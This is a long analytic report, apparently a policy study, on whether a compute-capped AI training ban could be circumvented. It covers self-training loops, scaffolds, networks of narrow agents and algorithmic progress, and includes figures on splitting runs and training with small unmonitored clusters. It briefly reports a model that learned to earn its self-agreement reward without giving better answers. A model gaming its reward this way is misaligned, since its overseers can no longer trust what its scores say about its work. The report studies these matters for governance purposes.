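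Without amplification, repeated training does very little. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then trained each new version on the plain output of the one before. The traits usually faded or stayed the same, and grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials with generated documents. The experiment measured traits, not ability, but there is even less reason for ability to rise when the training answers are no better than the model's usual ones.

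### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a program that learned Go through this loop, starting from random play. Its neural network looks at a board, gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. The amplifier is a tree search, which explores possible continuations before choosing a move. It runs 1,600 simulations for each move, guided by the network, in about 0.4 seconds. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

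loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) × ln p(a) + c × ‖θ‖²

The game's result z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and v is the network's prediction of z. The search gives move a the probability π(a), and the network gives it p(a). The last term discourages large parameters θ. The middle term is an ordinary distillation loss, with the search as the teacher and the network without search as the student.

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games it played against itself. The table gives the final ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

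| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

The network alone played at about the level of a human professional, and search added 2,130 Elo points. By the standard Elo formula, the network without search would win about one game in 200,000 against itself with search. It never came close to playing as well without search, and according to Ord the loop ended when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. The loop still worked for 40 days, because each round needed only a network somewhat better than the last.

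The loop also took the program past the level it would have reached by learning from human games. Silver and colleagues trained an identical network to imitate expert games. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day of training.

Two of the usual reasons for the loop to stop didn't apply in Go. The game's exact rules were built into AlphaGo Zero, so its search could work out exactly which position would follow any move and who had won at the end. Silver and colleagues chose a scoring method that gives a definite result when a game ends early, because the methods people use don't. Amplification didn't run out either, because the opponent was the same program and improved at the same rate.

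A new network had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best one so far before it could generate training games. This threshold was meant to avoid mistaking luck for progress. For two equal players, the standard error over 400 games is about 2.5 percentage points, so the threshold was two standard errors above an even score.

### What a scaffold can compute that a single pass can't

Language models have checkers this good only for some work, such as formal proofs and code with thorough tests. Even there, a model may be unable to learn to do without its scaffold what it can do with it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) proves that for one kind of problem this limit is built into the network, if a widely believed conjecture is true.

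The problem is to decide whether any route leads from one given place to another on a map of N places joined by one-way roads. A scaffold can solve this with a model that can only answer whether a road runs directly from one place to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the places it has reached, uses the model to check for roads from those places to others, adds any new places, and repeats until it finds no more. This takes at most N² questions and a few bits of memory for each place.

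A model that has to answer in one pass has a harder task, because a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of steps in sequence, however large the map, although each step can do a lot of work in parallel. The problems that networks of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve form a class called TC⁰. Route-finding is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, and most experts believe that NL contains problems outside TC⁰. If they are right, no such network can answer correctly for every map.

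Letting the model write a short piece of reasoning first doesn't help. If the length of the reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the size of the map, there are few enough possible texts for a slightly deeper circuit to check all of them at once, so the model is still in TC⁰.

The theorem concerns the worst case as maps grow without limit, and it doesn't apply to long reasoning. In one experiment, Gai and colleagues trained small models to write out part of a 20-step calculation before answering. Models that wrote out only a few steps did far worse than the same models with a scaffold, but those that wrote out 19 or 20 did as well as they did with the scaffold. Leading models routinely write long reasoning, so they can carry out many searches that a single pass can't.

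Gai and colleagues tested directly whether a model can learn to match its own scaffold. They put a tiny model, with 0.68 million parameters, inside a search scaffold for bracket-matching and box-pushing puzzles, then trained other models on records of the searches. Models that started as copies of the original stayed close to its level, well below the scaffold's, and 20 times as much data barely helped. Larger models closed most or all of the gap.

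The same thing happened with competition maths. Qwen3-1.7B, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, solved about 31% of the test problems without a scaffold. A branching scaffold raised this to 43.6% by calling the model 64 times to produce separate solutions, then 21 more times to merge them in groups until one remained. A student of the same size, trained on the scaffold's records, levelled off near 36%. Retraining every parameter instead of a small added set made little difference, but a student with 4 billion parameters scored higher than the scaffold. The larger model probably started out stronger, so the training may not account for all of its lead.

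A training ban makes one remedy, moving to a larger student, difficult. A developer working with a small open model can switch to a larger existing one, but a developer already using the largest model can't, because anything larger would need a new pre-training run above the threshold.

However, the 1.7-billion-parameter student absorbed about 40% of the scaffold's gain, and AlphaGo Zero improved for weeks even though its network was far weaker than its search. Whether the loop would continue depends on how well the 36% student does back in the scaffold. Gai and colleagues showed that a model can't fully replace its scaffold, but they ran only one round of training, which doesn't rule out further gains from repeated rounds.

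They also found that branching scaffolds of five to seven calls gave no clear gain to QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning on olympiad proofs. A scaffold of 40 calls did help, but its records ran to about 1.4 million tokens, more than five times what the model can read at once. A developer could still train the model on the final proofs alone, but it would then see none of the search that produced them.

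### What repeated rounds have achieved

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, ran the loop with an exact checker and no stronger teacher. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote short programs that transform text, trained on the ones that worked, and repeated the process. Over two rounds, the share of problems it could solve within eight tries rose by 6.4 and then 2.3 percentage points on the easier set, and by 3.2 and then 3.9 points on the harder set. The two gains on the harder set are too close to count as acceleration.

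Strozzi also compared the trained model with the original at a much larger budget of 64 tries. The trained model did better with eight tries, but the original did better with 64 in all four repetitions of the experiment. Training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but had slightly narrowed the range of solutions it could reach.

That result doesn't always hold. Strozzi cites ProRL, a 2025 experiment with far longer training, in which a model learned to solve problems that the original failed at any number of attempts. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found both outcomes in the same models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). They used reinforcement learning on 48,000 maths problems to train two open models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters. On maths, the trained models usually did better than the originals with one attempt but worse when both had 1,024.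 On BoxNet, a task that the original 14-billion-parameter model rarely solved, training raised that model's score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024.

Cheng and colleagues think the training mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. In a set of attempts at one question, the larger model used an average of 3.24 different strategies before training and 2.66 after. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that the original model hadn't used in 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies may be new, but the original might have used them if given more attempts.

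In several other experiments with more rounds, the gains shrank. In *Search-E1* (2026), a model that answers questions with a search engine improved from 0.413 to 0.438 over three rounds, with smaller gains towards the end. *ImProver 2* (2026), which trains a model to rewrite formal proofs, reports that most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds and that later rounds added little or made the results worse. In *Better, Faster* (2026), two standard methods improved a model's answers to medical questions for a few rounds and then made them worse. A version that gave more weight to difficult examples kept improving the answers over five rounds, but by less each time.

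The models in these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, and most trained briefly. Nobody has published a comparable test on frontier models, whose developers have far more problems to train them on. The small experiments suggest that most of the gain from a fixed set of problems comes in the first few rounds, and that developers who want more must keep finding harder problems whose solutions can be checked reliably.

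### How far the gains carry to tasks without a checker

A model that got better only at maths and programming would not have general capability, but the loop could still lead there if skills learned on checkable tasks helped with the rest. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, tested this by comparing many trained open models with their originals and by training models on one field at a time. They found large gains on tasks like the training material. On other tasks the gains were inconsistent, and they could vanish when the task needed a different kind of reasoning. Cheng and colleagues also found uneven effects, with identical maths training moving their two models in opposite directions on many other tasks.

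Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, separated the effect of the training questions from that of the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 questions at a time. Some runs rewarded correct maths answers. Others used open-ended requests and a reward model, a second network that its developers had trained on human preferences to score replies. The table gives the results in per cent.

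| Training | Maths (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths with an exact checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Conversation with a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Maths, then conversation | 83.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 80.3 |

Training on maths questions improved programming by 24 points, even though almost none of the questions involved programming. It also improved conversation, but reached only about half the AlpacaEval score of training with a reward model. An earlier model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers, from many subjects, didn't close that gap, scoring 30.3 on the same test.

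Training on conversation improved maths almost as much as training on maths did, although the reward model never saw a correct answer. Training on 1,000 conversation questions produced more than half of the maths gain. This suggests that much of the gain in both cases came from skill the model already had, which a little training of almost any kind brought out.

A reward model lets the loop run where no exact checker exists, but its judgment comes from outside the model being trained and doesn't improve as that model does. A language model also judges the conversation tests, so part of the gain may come from a style that such judges score highly. When Yin and colleagues changed the judge to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, though the models ranked in the same order.

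A model can also check its own output, but the results are worse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which a model was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The model improved at first, but with longer training it learned to earn the reward without giving better answers, and its performance collapsed.

A reliable checker can still mislead if developers use it on too few examples. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied loops that rewrite a model's instructions and leave its parameters alone. When the loops used 16 questions to choose which version to keep, the measured gain on one task was 38.8 points and the real gain was 19.2. On another task, the measured gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was about 1. AlphaGo Zero could play 400 games for each decision because a game took only computing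 time. If a person has to read each answer, a test of that size takes a lot of work in every round.

### What a cap on post-training does to the loop

Most published experiments with the loop use far less compute than the MIRI agreement's post-training cap of 10²³ FLOP, and less than its reporting level of 10²² FLOP. One of Yin and colleagues' runs took 20 to 27 chip-hours, or roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP. Cheng and colleagues' main run on the 14-billion-parameter model produced 1.6 million answers. Even if every answer had reached the maximum length, the run would have needed about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

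A frontier model would have less room under the cap. If it has 10¹¹ active parameters and uses two operations per parameter to write a token and six to train on it, as assumed earlier, a run at the cap could write and train on 1.25 × 10¹¹ tokens.

| Length of one attempt | Attempts in a run of 10²² FLOP | Attempts in a run of 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens, such as a hard maths problem | 1.25 million | 12.5 million |
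| 1 million tokens, such as a long programming job | 12,500 | 125,000 |
| 10 million tokens | 1,250 | 12,500 |

The cap would therefore allow plenty of practice on short problems with definite answers, where the loop already works best. It would limit practice much more on projects that take days, because each attempt uses many tokens and few succeed at first.

Several runs under the cap could largely replace one above it. Training proceeds in small steps, and a developer can save the parameters at any point and resume later, so a pause makes almost no technical difference. In Yin and colleagues' table, the model trained on maths and then trained further in a second run got higher maths and Arena-Hard scores than either single run produced. The agreement's wording leaves open whether inspectors should treat repeated runs as one, and therefore whether this is permitted.

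The benefit would shrink with each run. Cheng and colleagues found that performance over the range they tested fitted this rule well:

score = R₀ + B × ln(C / C₀)

C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, and the other terms are constants for a given model and test. Every doubling of C adds the same amount. If runs at the cap add up perfectly, ten of them match one run ten times as large, but the tenth adds only about 15% as much as the second. When Cheng and colleagues trained for longer, the model trained only on maths kept following this pattern, while the one trained on maths and programming began to level off. If levelling off is typical, neither extra runs nor a higher cap would gain a developer much.

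The cap also misses most of the computation if it counts only the training step. AlphaGo Zero's final version was trained on about 6 billion board positions. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the search evaluated more than 9 trillion positions to produce that training data, so amplification through search took several hundred times as much computation as learning. The MIRI agreement counts self-play towards its limits.

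But the compute a model used earlier to write answers, in ordinary use, apparently doesn't count toward the cap. A company might use a lot of compute on customers' hard problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and train on them months later. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds. The cap allows training on about 17 million successful answers of 10,000 tokens each, and writing all the attempts, including the failures, takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 33 times the cap. 100,000 H100s could do that in about nine hours, while 16 would need more than six years.

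Small clusters are at a disadvantage in the training step too. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s could complete 100 runs just under the reporting level in two years, totaling ten times the cap. But Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters wouldn't fit in the cluster's memory, even at one byte each. Strozzi trained on a single graphics card by compressing a 4-billion-parameter model and adjusting a small set of added parameters. People working out of inspectors' sight would have to use smaller models like this one, which are the hardest to train to do what a scaffold does.

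## Judging whether many narrow systems add up to a general one

Scaffolds, distillation and self-training all start from a general model and try to get more out of it. A developer could instead train many small systems, each for one kind of task, and connect them. No training run would come near a threshold, but the connected systems might together be general.

### The case that they can

Eric Drexler gave the fullest early version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler, an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was writing a month before OpenAI published GPT-2, when translating text, recognising faces and playing Go each took a separate neural network. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing set of services, where a service is any task that a system does for a person or another system.

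Drexler took the large organisation as his model. A chemical company handles organic chemistry, financial management, mechanical engineering and customer relations, though no employee is an expert in all four. These fields have little to do with each other, so people can learn them separately and at the same time. He expected the same to hold for machines, with many loosely connected training processes in place of one enormous run.

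To explain how the services could become general, Drexler described a space in which every possible task is a point and similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a region of the space, and the gaps are tasks that no service can do. A request that falls into a gap goes to a second layer of services, which build new ones. They might train a network for the task, which takes data, computing and time the first time such a request comes in. Behind them is a layer of AI research systems, which is slower and needs more resources but could invent methods that the second layer lacks. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, his slides for a workshop in January 2019, Drexler wrote that "Automated service development is general intelligence". He concluded that a set of services that can keep extending itself by building new ones already is general AI.

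A training ban would hardly restrict the supply of such services. Drexler estimated that training the image and speech recognisers of the time took about 10¹⁹ FLOP and training a translation system about 10²¹. Both are below the 10²² at which the MIRI agreement requires approval. The unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could do the first in about ten minutes and the second in under 18 hours, so in two years it could train a thousand systems the size of that translator. Finding the data and designing the systems would hold a developer back more than the ban would.

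Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated the idea for language-model agents in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall short of general ability but have complementary skills and tools. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. Agent A, the orchestrator, asks Agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings, Agent D writes code to analyse the trends, and Agent A combines the results.

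Tomašev and colleagues expect economic incentives to lead in this direction, because a frontier model costs too much for most tasks and businesses will choose cheaper agents that are good enough. Shared standards for communication between agents make it easier to find and combine them. General ability could then build up gradually as agents gain skills, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces an orchestrator that is better at assigning work. People might also fill some of the gaps by doing narrow or physical jobs for a network that sets its own objectives, which they would count as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense.

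Part of their case is out of date. They pointed out that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a person more than about three hours, but frontier models can now finish some that take a week. As single models improve, a patchwork of narrow systems has less time to become general first. A ban would reverse this, because single models would stop improving while the patchwork could keep growing.

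### What a coordinator has to do

A collection of narrow systems needs a coordinator, either a person or a system, to divide a new problem into parts, choose a specialist for each, and notice and fix mistakes. In the financial example, Agent A has to know what a good analysis contains, see that a news story contradicts a filing, and judge whether Agent D's trend means anything. That takes much of the ability of a human analyst. If the coordinator must understand every field well enough to do this, the collection is general only because it has a general coordinator.

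Matching a familiar request to an existing service is easier, and it is what Drexler's scheme needs most of the time. A small, specialised system can do it. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running AI, describes a model with 8 billion parameters trained to pick the right tool from a library of more than ten thousand. It beat a general model with 402 billion parameters on a standard test of this skill. Breaking up an unfamiliar problem is different, because there may be no examples to train on.

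Even a small share of unfamiliar steps can keep a set of specialists from covering most long jobs. Suppose each step of a job has a 95% chance of falling within some specialist's competence, and the steps are independent. The chance that specialists cover all of a 20-step job is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To cover 90% of such jobs, they would need to cover 99.5% of steps. A specialist may also get a covered step wrong.

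The result improves if the system can notice gaps and fill them. Let c be the original coverage, n the share of gaps that the system notices and f the share of those that it fills. Coverage per step becomes:

c + (1 − c) × n × f

| Gaps noticed | Noticed gaps filled | Coverage per step | 20-step jobs fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 95% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 96.25% | 47% |
| 50% | All | 97.5% | 60% |
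| 90% | 50% | 97.25% | 57% |
| 90% | 90% | 99.05% | 83% |

Detecting gaps matters as much as filling them. A system that could build any specialist on demand but detected only half of its gaps would still fail to cover 40% of jobs. Narrow systems are often bad at detecting their own limits. For example, an image classifier with a fixed list of labels assigns one of them to every picture, even if none fits. The coordinator therefore has to detect the gaps, which again requires broad knowledge.

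The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic for routine work, since gaps tend to cluster in unusual jobs. Developers can also reuse each specialist once they have built it. Suppose the missing 5% consists of 100 kinds of step, all equally common. Specialists for 50 of them would bring coverage to 60% of jobs, and specialists for 90 would bring it to 90%. If each specialist takes 10²¹ FLOP, the 16-chip cluster could train all 90 in a little over nine weeks. This would work for an insurance office, where the same kinds of step keep coming back, but it wouldn't help much with a research project or a company in crisis, where the difficult steps are new each time. General capability means competence at tasks like those.

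Drexler's answer is that the services that build other services can handle new steps too. His argument then depends almost entirely on those services, because a system that can build a specialist for any task has the generality that the specialists lack. He expected them to be made up of narrower services, with jobs such as interpreting what people ask for, suggesting designs, requesting clarification and testing the product. A service that tests a product against a specification could be narrow, but one that interprets whatever a person might ask for is hard to describe that way. In practice, developers have got machines to interpret such requests by training them on text about nearly everything.

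### Teams against single models

Recent experiments show how much more a team of AI systems can do than its members can individually. They can't show whether narrow systems alone would be enough for general AI, because the researchers built the teams from language models.

The most careful comparison of single agents and teams is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, alone and in four kinds of team, with the same computing budget for teams and single agents. Using a team changed performance by −0.3% on average, but the effect varied widely. On financial analysis, the best kind of team raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On a planning test set in a crafting game, every kind of team did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

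The records of the runs show the reason for the difference. A financial question splits naturally into news, company filings and operations, which separate agents can investigate at the same time. In the game, a single agent asked to make a stone wall looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The messages between them used up the budget.

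Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could do more than about 45% of a set of tasks. On software repair, where most models were past that point, every kind of team did slightly worse than one agent. Teams would therefore help an old model most in areas where it is weak and the work divides easily. But the budgets averaged only 4,800 tokens, and a ban wouldn't stop anyone from giving each agent far more.

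In *An Exact Generate-Transform Decomposition of Small-LLM Team Scaling Across Orchestration Architectures*, Bertalanic and Fortuna (2026) arranged models of 7 to 9 billion parameters in eight kinds of team and raised the number of calls per problem from 3 to 30. Accuracy rose by up to 17 points on arithmetic word problems and by 4 to 6 points on programming. On three sets of multiple-choice questions, covering science and other academic subjects, no team gained more than about 4 points.

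They split a team's accuracy into parts:

accuracy = O × s + (1 − O) × g

Here O is the chance that at least one agent proposes the right answer, s is the chance that the final answer is right if an agent has proposed it, and g is the chance that the team finds the right answer if none has. Suppose a larger team raises O from 60% to 80%, but the agent that gives the final answer has more wrong proposals to sort through, so s falls from 90% to 70%. If g is zero, accuracy only rises from 54% to 56%. Something similar happened on two of the multiple-choice sets. The kind of team that did best on arithmetic, which pairs each proposal with a critic, also proposed more right answers on these sets, but lost most of the benefit before the final answer.

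Combining different small models can work better than using copies of one. *Slm-mux* (2025) reports that two small models together beat Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger general model, on graduate-level science questions and school maths, and matched it on harder maths. The method depends on choosing models with different strengths, such as one better at algebra and one better at geometry. According to *OrchSLM* (2026), routing questions well among small models requires combining several kinds of evidence, including the task type, each model's expertise and how far the models' answers agree.

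Small models can also take over much of the routine work. *Exstill* cites an estimate by Belcak and colleagues that they could handle 40% to 70% of the calls that three agent systems make to large models, at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost per call, or less. That would still leave at least 30% of calls for the large model. If those calls were spread at random, fewer than one in a thousand 20-call jobs could run without it.

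The Tokyo company Sakana AI trained a coordinator for three frontier models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions. Fugu picks one of the models for each input. Fugu-Ultra writes a plan of up to five steps, specifying each step's task, the model that does it and the earlier results that model receives. Sakana trained Fugu-Ultra by reinforcement learning, with a full reward when the plan led to the right answer, half when the plan was usable but the answer was wrong, and nothing when the plan was unusable. The table compares both versions with the best of the three models on each test.

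| Test | Fugu-Ultra | Fugu | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software changes (SWE-Bench Pro) | 73.7 | 59.0 | 69.2 (Opus 4.8) |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal Bench 2.1) | 82.1 | 80.2 | 78.2 (GPT-5.5) |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 50.0 | 47.2 | 49.8 (Opus 4.8) |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 95.5 | 95.5 | 94.3 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Finding details in long texts (MRCRv2) | 93.6 | 86.6 | 94.8 (GPT-5.5) |

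The gains on the two coding tests are useful, and Sakana compares them to those from a new generation of models. But a five-step plan uses more computing than one model working alone, so part of the lead may come from extra inference. Choosing a specialist is also difficult. On SWE-Bench Pro, Fugu scored ten points lower than Opus alone.

Sakana AI concludes that progress in AI need not depend only on access to the largest training runs. This is true of its own product, Fugu, which raised the best available score on several tests without Sakana training a larger model. That result is directly relevant to a ban, but all three models that Fugu coordinates are general, and each came from a very large run.

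### How coordination fails

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied why multi-agent systems for research, programming, web browsing and document search fail. The agents that carried out individual tasks caused 32.4% of the failures, and the orchestrator, which decides what to do next, caused most of the rest. In further tests, models that reasoned well on isolated problems often did badly as orchestrators. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the growing record of other agents' work that the orchestrator has to keep in view as it makes decisions.

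This supports the objection that the coordinator is the hard part, but a result from Kim and colleagues seems to contradict it. They tested teams that mixed strong and weak models from the same company on a web research test. In all three companies' families, teams with a weak coordinator and strong workers beat teams with a strong coordinator and weak workers. With Anthropic's models, a weak coordinator and strong workers scored 0.42, while a team of only strong models scored 0.32.

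Zhu and colleagues counted where failures began, whereas Kim and colleagues measured what happened when they swapped models. Most of the difficulty in web research is in the searching, so strong workers can make up for a poor plan. The weak coordinators were also general language models, such as GPT-5 nano and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the experiment shows that a coordinator can be less capable than its workers, but not that it can be narrow.

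*Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) places more weight on how agents communicate. In its experiments, a group reached agreement reliably only when every agent could exchange information with every other, and extra rounds of discussion didn't make up for a poor communication structure. Better software can fix a poor structure without any training. But some of the tasks, such as electing a leader, require agents to pass messages correctly but not to understand a new problem.

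Checking results is another part of a coordinator's job. Kim and colleagues estimated that, compared with a single agent, errors multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results, and 4.4 times when they had a coordinator. Once the researchers accounted for how efficiently each team worked, this difference explained little about which teams succeeded, so the figures are better evidence that checking catches mistakes than that it decides the outcome.

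The coordinator objection shows that narrow systems would probably not become general on their own, but it is weaker under a training ban. The ban would leave existing general models running, and a developer could use one as the coordinator from the first day. The specialists would then add depth in particular fields to an AI that was already broad. How general the combined system became would depend mostly on how well the existing model handled steps for which it had no specialist.

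### The two meanings of "narrow"

People use "narrow" for two very different kinds of system. Developers train one kind from scratch on data from a single field. AlphaGo Zero is a clear example, because its network contains nothing about contracts or chemistry for different instructions to bring out.

The other is a product for one field that developers build on a general model. A medical assistant, for example, starts as a model trained on text about almost everything, and its developers then train it further on medical text and questions. It may answer only medical questions, but much of its other knowledge is usually still in the weights. An owner with access to the weights could recover that knowledge with different instructions or a little more training.

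Most of the specialists in recent proposals are of this second kind. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues for replacing one large model with many specialists and a router that chooses among them, but concedes that many of the specialists will derive from general foundation models. Tomašev and colleagues note that the agents in a patchwork may be copies of a single base model that differ in their tools and scaffolds. Such a patchwork starts with a general model and gives copies of it different jobs, rather than building generality from narrow parts.

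This distinction matters for a ban that exempts application-specific AI. Training a program from scratch to learn protein structures produces a better protein program, but further training a general model on medical questions may produce a better general model. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on maths questions improved programming by 24 points, which shows how widely the gains from such further training can spread. A drafter could ask what a system was trained from, which is easier to check than what its owner intends to use it for.

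### Whether specialists keep their lead

If specialist models were clearly better than general ones in their own fields, companies would have a strong reason to build networks of them. Medicine has the most comparisons, and the results are mixed. Nearly all involve specialists built on general models. *LiveMedBench* (2026), *PsychiatryBench* (2025) and *MEDSYN* (2026) compare medical models with leading general ones. *Medmarks* (2026) also compares medical models with the general models they were built from. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) makes a similar comparison in science, using questions about real experiments.

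| Test | Specialist | General model |
|---|---|---|
| *LiveMedBench* | 25.6% (Baichuan M3) | 39.2% (GPT-5.2) |
| *PsychiatryBench* | 78.5% (MedGemma) | 80.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| *MEDSYN*, heart and lung cases | 64.1% (average of medical models) | 60.0% (average of proprietary models) |
| *Medmarks*, first part | 0.552 (Baichuan-M2) | 0.559 (Qwen3 30B) |
| *Medmarks*, second part | 0.476 (Baichuan-M2) | 0.413 (Qwen3 30B) |
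| *Science Edge Evaluation* | 25.0% (average of 4 models) | 37.3% (average of 24 models) |

The *Medmarks* figures are win rates against other models, and the rest are scores. The general models are ahead on four of the six lines, twice by a wide margin, but the specialists are often much smaller. *LiveMedBench* attributes the gap to size and broader training, and *Science Edge Evaluation* warns that its comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of scale and training. In heart and lung cases, the medical models were well ahead of general open models ten times their size, which averaged 46%.

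*Medmarks* comes closer to separating the causes. Baichuan-M2, a medical model built on Qwen 2.5 32B, had a win rate of 0.552 on the first part, against 0.500 for its base model. Part of the gain came from training it to reason before answering. Qwen3 30B, a newer general model of about the same size, caught up without any medical specialisation.

That pattern has made specialising a poor investment, because the next general model often erases the lead. A ban would stop those models from arriving, so specialists would keep their lead for longer and companies would have more reason to build them. But specialising doesn't always improve a model. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The version with extra medical training understood medical jargon less well than the general one, but was more confident about it. The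 extra training had changed how strongly the model drew on its existing knowledge, without reorganising that knowledge.

### When the narrow task is AI research

Unlike a system that specialises in heart disease, one that specialises in AI research might fill a gap in tax law by building a tax specialist. For this reason Drexler put AI research at the centre of his argument. He reasoned that advances in AI will gradually automate all human tasks, including the parts of AI research that people still do. Each step in automating AI research would speed up the next. No single program would need to rewrite itself, because the improvement would happen across a collection of tools.

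The argument depends mostly on its first premise, which Drexler states as a hypothesis. It assumes that AI will keep advancing until it reaches every human task. Whether AI would do so under a ban is the question here, so the argument can't show that a ban would fail. It does show that a rule shouldn't treat AI research as one application among many. In the earlier formula, a good medical system raises coverage in medicine, while a good AI research system raises f, the share of gaps that the collection can fill, in every field where there is data to train on.

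The two meanings of "narrow" apply here too. By 2019, researchers had built programs that searched automatically for better network designs and training methods. People had to define each program's search space, and Drexler expected new search spaces and fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time. A language-model agent that does AI research can read papers, propose an idea that nobody specified in advance, write the code and interpret the result. It is much more useful than those programs, and is narrow only in that someone has given it a narrow job.

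Sakana tested Fugu-Ultra and three single models on work of this kind. Each system tried to improve the program that trains a small language model by changing the code, running it and keeping the changes that helped. Each ran 123 experiments over about 14 hours on one H100, and Sakana repeated the test three times. On average, Fugu-Ultra reduced the small model's error to 0.9774 bits per byte, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model. Repeated runs of the same system differed by more than that, so the test gives little evidence that a team of models does better research than one good model.

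All 123 experiments in the search also used, together, less than a hundredth of the computation at which the MIRI agreement requires approval, since one H100 at its full rated speed performs about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 14 hours. The agreement's training limits would allow thousands of searches like it, and only its restrictions on research would hinder them.

Limits on large training runs would still slow down an AI research system, because a change that helps a very small model doesn't always help a large one, and the developer couldn't run the large test to find out. This is much less of an obstacle for specialist models. They are already small, so the developer could use a method the system finds in small runs directly to train the next specialist.

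## Estimating the combined growth over several years of a ban

Better methods strengthen every permitted route at once, and their gains compound each year, so the speed of algorithmic progress affects a five-year forecast more than anything else. Published estimates of this speed range from about 1.5x to 60x a year.

### How quickly the computation for a given capability falls

The MIRI agreement's figure of a threefold fall each year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted them to a formula in which a model's error falls as its parameters N and training data D grow:

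error = P / (N × n)ᵃ + Q / (D × d)ᵇ

P, Q, a and b are constants. The multipliers n and d start at 1 and grow by a fixed percentage each year, so a better method counts as extra parameters or extra data. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the factor by which the required computation falls each year is the yearly growth factor of n times that of d.

In the best fit, the computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, which is a little under a threefold fall each year. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly fall of between 6.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Estimates for single inventions are even less certain. The transformer's 7.2-fold gain, which the MIRI drafters cite, has an interval of 3.3 to 46.

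Ho and colleagues warn against extending the trend too far. Over nine years it implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, but their data don't show even a 10,000-fold saving. They also measured only pre-training, and only by how well models predict text.

Most newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability, and its main method gives about sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess is tenfold a year including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though he says this guess could easily change from day to day.

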